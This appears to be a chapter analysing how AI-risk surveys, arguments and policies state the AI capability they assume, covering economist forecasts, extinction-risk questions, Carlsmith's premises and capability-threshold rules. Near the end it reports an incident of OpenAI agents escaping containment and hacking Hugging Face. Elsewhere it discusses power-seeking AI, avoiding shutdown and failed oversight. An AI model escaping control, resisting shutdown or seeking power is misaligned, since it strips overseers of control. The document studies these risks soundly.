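Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested Cunningham's view, which they quote as "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers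 reweighted their answers. Only two of them came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
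| Rapid | Outdo people at most mental and physical tasks; compress years of research into months or days; help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay their use. The rapid scenario comes close to AGI in Byrnes's sense. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, says the scenario includes AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The survey closed before most of 2026's results in mathematics, so the 14% may already be out of date, though that matters less for the forecasts that assume rapid progress.

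Respondents then forecast the economy four times, once according to their own expectations and once on the assumption of each scenario. These are median forecasts for about 2050 from the first set and from the rapid scenario, with the AI company employees and policy researchers combined as "AI experts":

| Outcome | Economists, own expectations | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
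|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 75% | 80% | 80% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% at the start of 2025. It can fall a long way while unemployment barely rises, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

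If AI progresses rapidly and machines outdo people at most tasks, the median economist expects US growth to be lower than its average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. But economists were very unsure, and their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in this scenario were 1% and 7%.

### Splitting up the variance

To find out where the disagreement came from, Karger and colleagues divided up the variance, a standard measure of how spread out the forecasts were. They did this in four steps for growth in 2030.

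1. Each economist had given a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three.
2. An economist's overall forecast must be an average of the forecasts for rapid progress and for everything else, weighted by how likely each is. The researchers used this to work out what each economist implicitly expected in the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They dropped economists whose answers couldn't be reconciled.
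3. They pooled all the curves. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve.
4. They split the total variance into the part inside the scenarios and the part between them. Then they split each part again, into economists' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another.

| Source of variance in 2030 growth forecasts | Share |
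|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what growth would be in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for every other outcome they analysed, and conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, contrary to Cunningham's view.

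Economists disagree about AI's future despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.8% and 60%. This disagreement adds little variance because they think growth depends little on which scenario occurs. Suppose two economists both expect 3.4% growth with rapid progress and 2.4% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are still close, at 2.5% and 2.7%.

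The published figures allow a rough check. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress and *d* is the difference it makes to average growth, the variance between the two scenarios is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². The total variance was about 2.23, and about 5.1% of that, or 0.114, was between the scenarios. With *p* at 0.14, *d* is about one percentage point.

If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points instead of one, but otherwise answered the same way, the variance between scenarios would be a hundred times larger. Disagreement about which scenario will occur would contribute about 0.67, compared with 0.36 for disagreement within scenarios, and Cunningham would be right about these same economists. The two findings may therefore not conflict. Cunningham's list includes models in which very capable AI raises growth to 18% or more. Hardly any of the surveyed economists seem to believe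 those models, but for people who do, growth depends almost entirely on whether such AI arrives.

The 16.1% also includes disagreements unrelated to AI. For example, economists who differ in how much they worry about an ageing population will give different growth forecasts in every scenario. On average, the economists gave the slow and moderate scenarios a combined probability of 86%, so much of this disagreement may be about ordinary growth.

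### Bottlenecks or a weaker machine?

Economists predicted that machines that outdo people at most tasks would add only about a point to growth. They may have accepted the scenario but expected something else to hold the economy back. Their written explanations mostly suggest this. They mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, an ageing population, trade wars, and the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity.

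*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the divide largely to such bottlenecks, or "weak links". If a job has ten equally long steps and AI does nine of them instantly, the job still takes a tenth of the original time, however much better the AI gets at those nine. An economist can accept that AI will be very capable and still reason this way, without any premise shift.

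But highly capable AI would remove some of these bottlenecks more easily than others. Voters and courts could still slow things down however good the AI was. The delay with electricity is weaker evidence, because factory owners had to work out how to reorganise production, and in the rapid scenario AI could do much of that planning while robots did much of the work. An economist who expects an equally long delay needs a bridge premise, perhaps that people would still insist on approving each change.

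Some respondents may instead have answered about a weaker system than the one described. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the rapid scenario most often assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. The scenario specified what robots could do, so these respondents changed its assumptions about capability.

Karger and colleagues don't think this affected the decomposition much, because respondents tended to depart from the scenario in the same direction. That is a fair defence, since a mistake that everyone shares adds no disagreement, but it doesn't apply to the medians. If most respondents assumed robots weaker than the scenario's, 3.5% is their forecast for a less capable AI than the one in the scenario.

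Some of the detailed forecasts would make more sense if that had happened. Under rapid progress, economists expected business and analytical jobs to keep roughly their present share of the labour force, about 20%, until 2050. Yet in that scenario, AI outperforms every paralegal and clerical worker by 2030, at no greater cost. The economists might believe that people will find new office work alongside such AI, or they might not have been picturing AI that capable. The scenario also describes only 2030, so respondents had to decide for themselves how much further AI would improve by 2050.

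The survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts too close to the past. This would especially affect conditional forecasts if people generally shift their estimates less when they suppose something than when they learn it. Economists still raised their growth forecast for 2050 by a percentage point when they assumed rapid AI progress, and they gave a wider range of plausible outcomes.

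The forecasts give little support to Byrnes's claim that economics training is to blame. The public's median forecast for growth under rapid progress was 4.5%, and the AI experts' was only 5.3%. If respondents were picturing a weaker AI, people who had never studied economics were apparently doing it too. Byrnes also warns that GDP is a poor measure of change, since a cheap new technology could transform daily life without adding much to GDP. A low growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that someone has failed to imagine AGI.

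Each explanation probably applies to some respondents. The economists' reasons show that many had thought about what would limit a very capable AI, but the departures on robotics show that some had considered a different AI from the one they were asked about. The published results don't show how many.

### Powerful AI by 2100

An earlier project was about catastrophe instead of growth. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, because the opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed.

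The two groups began and ended far apart on how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worriers' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

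The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worriers 88%, that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100. The researchers defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives the rough risk if powerful AI exists: 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worriers. On these numbers, the whole dispute appears to be about what capable AI would do.

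The researchers got a different result when they asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the worriers and 2450 among the sceptics.

So the two groups agreed about powerful AI but may have imagined very different systems. AI could surpass people in 96% of domains and still depend on them for the rest, and some sceptics did expect a "long tail" of tasks that would need humans. Some also thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, which the definition didn't require. Rosenberg and colleagues list one main source of disagreement that is clearly about capability, the time until AI is far beyond humans in all relevant domains. They also list three that are not clearly about capability: whether AI would develop dangerous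 goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

Some individual sceptics gave both kinds of reason. One said that AGI or superintelligence would take longer to build, that it would then take some time to become misaligned, and that killing all humans would take a long time after that. The first reason is about when such AI will be built, and the other two are about what would happen if it were.

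The gap was much smaller over a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI and the worriers 40%. We would expect this if much of the dispute were about timing, because 2450 falls well within a thousand years. But the researchers had also widened the list of outcomes to include the loss of half the human population and very low well-being, so the longer period can't explain all of the narrowing.

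The 2450 figure is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the question about displacing humans depends on much more than how capable AI is. People might take the advice of AI systems that served them faithfully, or deliberately hand their resources to AI successors, and it isn't obvious whether either would count as displacement. A sceptic could expect superintelligence in 2080 and still think people would be in charge for centuries. The institute says more research is needed on when the sceptics expect superintelligence.

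Participants' conditional forecasts suggest that agreeing on when capable AI would arrive wouldn't have settled the dispute. The researchers calculated how much closer the two sides would move if they learned the answers to various questions. One of the most effective questions was whether testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Learning whether transformative economic growth had occurred by 2070 would be expected to widen the gap by about three percentage points for the median pair of opponents. If the two sides had differed only about timing, such news should have brought them closer.

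Short-term economic growth made almost no difference to the gap, so finding out whether the economists or the AI experts forecast 2030 growth more accurately would probably do little to settle the argument about catastrophe.

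## How should a survey state the capability it asks about?

If a survey question about AI risk doesn't say how capable the AI is, each respondent has to assume a level of capability, usually without stating it. Some of the best-known questions of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal edition in October 2025, but its newest answers are from October 2023.

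### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and include the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the rest of the wording differs.

| Cause named before the outcome | Words after the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
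| "future AI advances causing" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the questions specifies what the AI can do. Someone who answers 5% might think that a machine like A's planner is certain to exist and has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, or that it has a 5% chance of existing and would certainly destroy humanity if built.

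Losing control of advanced AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so the answer to the second question should be no higher than the answer to the first. It was higher, as in 2022. The 2023 means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps "advanced AI systems" made people picture a more capable machine than "AI advances" did, or perhaps people judge any disaster more likely when the question includes how it would happen. The survey can't separate these explanations.

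Another question did state a capability, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

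That 9% mean is hard to reconcile with the 16.2% for extinction from AI advances in general. If everyone gave HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing, the average risk without HLMI would have to be 81%, because 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 81 = 16.2. A risk that high makes sense only for people who expect weaker AI to destroy humanity before HLMI arrives. Some respondents probably had different machines in mind for the two questions. The format may also have mattered, since dividing 100% among five outcomes could lower the figure for each.

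Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reused the first question, putting it word for word to 241 language models in November 2026. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers surveyed earlier. Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing their training data, including published polls of experts. Their agreement therefore doesn't mean that the question is clear.

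In the prompt, Kauk also asked for the most likely cause, and described one of the four options as the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans". The models chose that option in 88% of their answers. So although the survey question did not specify a capability, the rest of the prompt suggested one.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for an audience at Harvard and added a condition containing the word "unimpeded". The median answer was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the answer format and the year had also changed, so nobody can tell how much the added condition affected the answers. The researchers could have tested this by giving each version to a random half of the audience.

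### Sixty-nine years between tasks and jobs

The surveys also asked when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

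AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two sets of answers and gets a median of 2073. It also finds that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the other date, so readers have mostly seen the earlier of two dates for what may be the same event.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The 2024 edition also suggests that people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, in which case they were forecasting machines with different abilities.

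Or they may have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines. Both questions included the plain instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so these respondents would have missed or ignored it. Researchers therefore have to tell people what to imagine and also check that they understood.

### Four ways to describe an uneven machine

An AI might beat every human at mathematics and programming, be about as good as an average professional at other desk work, and be unable to do physical jobs. A survey could describe this AI with a label, a level on a scale, a score or a scenario.

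Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI or similar ideas. One already covered the chatbots of 2023, while another includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among its tests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that an AI could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. It recommends asking instead about specific dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated hacking, expert virology and autonomous AI research.

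Defining the label helps, but the definition has to stay the same. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page sets a much harder standard, requiring AGI to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

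Morris and colleagues propose a scale, "Levels of AGI", that rates how well a system performs separately from how broadly. A "Competent AGI" matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" matches the 90th percentile. Both the uneven machine and a machine with only average programming skill would be Competent AGIs. If the survey is about takeover, the difference between them could matter a great deal, because the uneven machine might be able to break into almost any computer.

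Morris and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that developers publish each model's mixture of levels. A survey question that only says "suppose a Competent AGI exists" leaves that mixture out. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has only two degrees of breadth, "narrow" and "general", and propose five. More degrees would show how many kinds of task a system can do, but not which ones.

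Stating the capability as a score has a similar weakness, because very different systems can get the same score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests AI in ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each area 10% of the total. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57% overall but 0% for storing long-term memories. A score of 90% could describe a system that is perfect in nine areas but can't remember anything new, or one that scores 90% in all ten.

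The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so lowers the total more when some areas are weak, gives 16%, and averaging over a range of methods gives 24%. The 16% is somewhat arbitrary, because Fourati replaces the zero for memory with a tiny positive number, and with a true zero the geometric mean would be zero.

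For questions about takeover, the bigger problem is that the score stops at 100%. The uneven machine gets no extra credit for being superhuman at mathematics, and a superintelligence could get the same total as a well-educated adult. The score also leaves out physical skills, so respondents asked how a 100% system would affect employment would have to guess whether it could control robots.

Scenarios can describe a capability in much more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like the ones the economists read, with similar conditions on cost and reliability. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", so the uneven machine surpasses that scenario in mathematics. But it falls short of the scenario's household robots because it can't load a dishwasher.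 LEAP told people to choose the scenario that fitted best "in sum", so two people who expected exactly this machine could choose different scenarios.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that leaving out a stagnation scenario may have pushed forecasts upwards. Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that people who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. Murphy added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true, which suggests that panellists disagreed about the present as well as the future.

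LEAP also asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and at first reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" hasn't given rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute corrected the wording after Bouchard and another critic objected.

### Rewriting an extinction question

A clearer question would state which tasks the AI can do, how reliably, at what cost, across how many fields and by what date. It would ask how likely each level of capability is, and then how likely the outcome is at each level. There is some precedent in a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical AI developments.

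The third extinction question is a good one to rewrite because it already has a time limit. Respondents would first answer it as it stands, on a separate page, to give an overall figure. They would then read these descriptions:

| Level | What the most capable AI can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Less than the middle level requires. This includes no improvement on the AI of 2026. |
| Middle | At least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, as well and as reliably as the median professional of 2025, for no more than that person's pay. |
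| High | Everything in the middle level. It also beats the best human teams at year-long projects in planning, persuasion, hacking and robotics, at least as reliably and for no more money. |

The new questions would be:

1. What is the highest level that any single AI system will reach by the end of 2126? Give a probability for each level, adding up to 100%. If AI causes the outcome in question 2 before then, count the highest level reached by that time.
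2. Suppose you learn that the highest level is low. How likely is it that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species by the end of 2126? Answer again for middle and for high.
3. Describe the AI you imagined at the high level. What could it do, and what couldn't it do?

The second question uses the phrase "suppose you learn" because the check below requires indicative answers, not subjunctive ones. It keeps the original wording of the outcome, even though "severe disempowerment" is vague, so that any difference from the old answers is more likely to come from its description of capability.

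Suppose one respondent answers as follows:

| Level | Probability of the level | Risk if it is the highest | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Middle | 45% | 2% | 0.90% |
| High | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.93% |

These answers imply an overall risk of about 6%, but the same person said 15% on the first page. They could reach 15% by raising the risk at the high level from 20% to about 56% and changing nothing else. Or they could keep all three risks and raise the probability of the high level from 25% to about 73%, lowering the other two probabilities proportionally. Perhaps they pictured a superhuman machine when they read the original question and forgot to allow for the chance that nobody builds one.

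The researchers should show the respondent both totals, ask which answers they want to change, and publish the answers from before and after any changes. Since people round their answers, the researchers should decide beforehand how large a mismatch must be before they ask about it.

A respondent can pass this check and still make a premise shift. Someone who pictures today's chatbots throughout might put the risk at 0.1% for every level and 0.1% overall, which is consistent. The third question is meant to catch this. A respondent who writes that the high-level AI "would lose track of what it was doing" hasn't accepted the description. Readers who haven't seen the probabilities should compare each account with the stated level, and the researchers should report the results with and without the respondents whose accounts don't match it.

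Reports of a survey's results also have to state any conditions in its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that most LEAP panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100, and then for the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), but a reader who didn't know that the second answer was conditional might think experts gave a 50% chance.

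### What the extra detail costs

The rewritten version asks for seven probabilities and a written description instead of one probability. It still doesn't fully describe machines with uneven abilities, because an AI that beats everyone at hacking but can't persuade anybody belongs in the middle level, alongside one that is average at both. Grading planning, persuasion, hacking and robotics separately as low, middle or high would produce 81 combinations.

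Murphy defended LEAP's three scenarios partly by saying that adding more would burden respondents more and make their answers worse. A survey about AI takeover could split only the middle level, according to whether the AI is superhuman at hacking. It could also save time by asking each person about one randomly chosen level, but researchers could then check consistency only for the group as a whole.

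Detailed questions can also make the answers look more exact than they are. If the respondent in the example would accept any figure from 10% to 40% for the risk at the high level, the overall risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, so reporting 5.93% would be misleading. Wording can also affect the answers even when the AI is clearly described. In the 2023 survey, two groups of researchers read the same definition of HLMI. The group that gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the group that gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

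Some respondents will find a scenario incoherent. For example, a respondent might think that no machine could out-persuade the best humans without having lived a human life, and so give the high level a probability of zero. The usual formula for the risk at that level then divides zero by zero. The survey should let this respondent decline to answer and say why, and shouldn't record that as a risk of zero. Researchers can still check the respondent's overall figure, because a level with zero probability adds nothing to the total. But the average risk at the high level will leave out many of the people who doubt that such AI is possible, so researchers should report how many declined.

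## How can a debate or a policy keep its capability premise fixed?

Survey researchers can ask respondents to describe the AI they imagined, and exclude answers about a different AI from the one the survey meant. Nobody checks people who argue in print or write laws this way. Some have tried to keep their capability premise from shifting by writing down their assumptions, and some companies and legislators have put capability thresholds into their rules.

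### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the case for AI risk into six premises about the years up to 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. That model includes a reasonably accurate account of what the AI would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but it isn't an APS system because its model covers only the board.

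Each later premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so readers know what they are supposing at every step. Carlsmith's probabilities were:

| Premise, supposing the ones above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
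| Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, though by May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. Someone who is certain that APS systems will become possible can replace the 65% with 100% and get about 8%. Someone who gives them only a 10% chance gets 0.8%. The list makes it obvious that these two people would agree about everything such AI would do.

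The phrase "some set of tasks" is the weak point, because it covers both an AI that beats everyone at hacking but is mediocre at everything else and an AI that beats everyone at everything. A reader might picture the hacking system when judging whether APS systems are possible, and a superintelligence when judging whether they could disempower humanity. Carlsmith acknowledges that his standard is imprecise and that he chose to include some weaker systems that might not be very threatening. He says readers should remember this when they assign probabilities. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. In a footnote, he concedes that his opening picture, of people creating agents much more intelligent than themselves, may require more capable AI than his first premise does.

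Other people can change the premise when they summarise it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's first property as "able to perform many important tasks at or above human level". That is a much lower standard than outperforming the best humans, and some AI systems of 2026 probably meet it. The review states that its claims differ from Carlsmith's, but a reader who combined its wording with his probabilities would shift the premise in a way that neither source does.

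### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper lists four ways one of these premises could be false. Scientists might never work out how to build such AI, or humanity might ban it. If it is built, its goals might give it no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

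They estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The risk is about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

On this list, B's evidence about chatbots belongs to the first survival story, but anyone who asks about controlling the AI is assuming that the first story has already failed.

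Cappelen and colleagues are less careful about what "extremely powerful" means. They define it as having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, which describes the AI by its effects and lets its abilities vary. To argue that such AI is coming, they say that millions of roughly human-level systems running the economy and the weapons could be enough. But their argument that oversight will fail is about "arbitrarily powerful" systems, which they say need arbitrarily reliable safety measures. Human-level systems are easier to build and arbitrarily powerful ones are harder to control, so each argument rests on the level of capability that best supports it.

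They have a partial answer. They argue that, over thousands of years, developers will keep building more powerful systems as long as the existing ones seem safe. That would connect the human-level systems to the arbitrarily powerful ones. But progress could stall somewhere between the two, or governments could impose a ban. AI is therefore less likely to surpass human level than to reach it, and the calculation should use the lower probability if the argument about oversight depends on the more powerful systems.

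Leonard Dung pointed out that Cappelen and colleagues' list of four ways to survive might be incomplete. For example, there might be many superhuman AIs, with the well-behaved ones restraining the rest. The method counts any way of surviving that isn't on the list as doom. If Dung's example had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, the estimated risk of doom would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%. In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. Dung suggests combining it with a more direct model of how a catastrophe would happen, which might give a lower bound.

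### What two opposing camps agreed on

The joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, notes that people had been using "strong AGI" in different senses. It defines the term as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. It also calls this "humans in the cloud".

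The AI 2027 side then conceded that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology: industries will adopt it gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably move to other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in turn that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade "would not be a normal technology", so they can no longer cite slow-moving hospitals as evidence that such an AI would have ordinary effects.

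But the two sides may still be supposing different things. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. They think nobody could develop it in a laboratory, because it would need a long period of feedback from the real world. So when they suppose strong AGI, they should imagine a world that has been using its predecessors for years. AI 2027 predicts that AI companies will automate their own research and that progress will then accelerate dramatically, so the world around its strong AGI may have had little time to adapt. The two sides could therefore disagree about what would happen in the month after strong AGI appeared, even if they supposed equally capable machines, because they had imagined different transitions, in Lewis's sense.

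All five authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". That prediction already looks poor after the mathematical results of 2026, though one can argue about whether mathematics is a science and how independently the models worked. The prediction concerned AI before strong AGI, the period that both sides had agreed to call normal. They now have to decide whether a machine that makes discoveries but can't do everything else still belongs in that period.

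### If-then commitments

A policy can be a conditional. In his 2024 paper "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction", Holden Karnofsky described promises that *if* an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, *then* its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. One such capability would be guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to do this can still support the promise, because it requires little of developers until a model has the capability.

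In a debate, A and B can suppose that an AI has a capability. A company with an if-then commitment has to find out whether its model has it, which has proved difficult. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping to make weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so in effect it treated a possible capability as enough to trigger the protections.

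In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The premise stayed fixed because the threshold applies to a speed-up that is either observed or expected, and Anthropic said which one it meant. Acting on an expectation can also be sensible if the protections take longer to prepare than the next model does.

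But anyone who hears only that Anthropic "met the threshold" may think that its current models already have the capability. Forecasts are also harder to check. Outsiders can test an existing model, but to assess a forecast they need the company's reasons for it, including a bridge premise from current models to future ones. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra is easier to check because it is about a model that testers can use.

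Companies can also weaken a commitment by changing its "then" part, even if the capability threshold stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless adequate protections were ready.

### Banning superintelligence

A law needs a more exact threshold than a debate does, because people may go to prison for crossing it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

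The ban's sponsors and the press have described the banned systems in several ways, and none of these descriptions matches the petition against superintelligence that many people had already signed.

| Where the wording comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Sponsors' summary, first definition | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so |
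| Sponsors' summary, second definition | AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Associated Press | AI that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Sanders's office | AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |

The summary is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The press wording comes from Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the office's statement comes from Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*.

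Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is at least arguable under the first definition in the summary, which doesn't say how broad a "broad range" is or whether the AI has to match an average person or an expert. A prosecutor could cite Astra's results in mathematics and hacking, and a defence lawyer could cite METR's finding that recent models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. The objection is much weaker under the second definition, since nobody has shown that an existing system could disempower humanity.

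The objection is strongest against the list of dangerous abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the law bans any system able to do such things, it would cover a present system that Sanders himself named. However, the summary lists unauthorised cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands among the capabilities that the new agency would remove from AI systems, which is different from banning the systems themselves.

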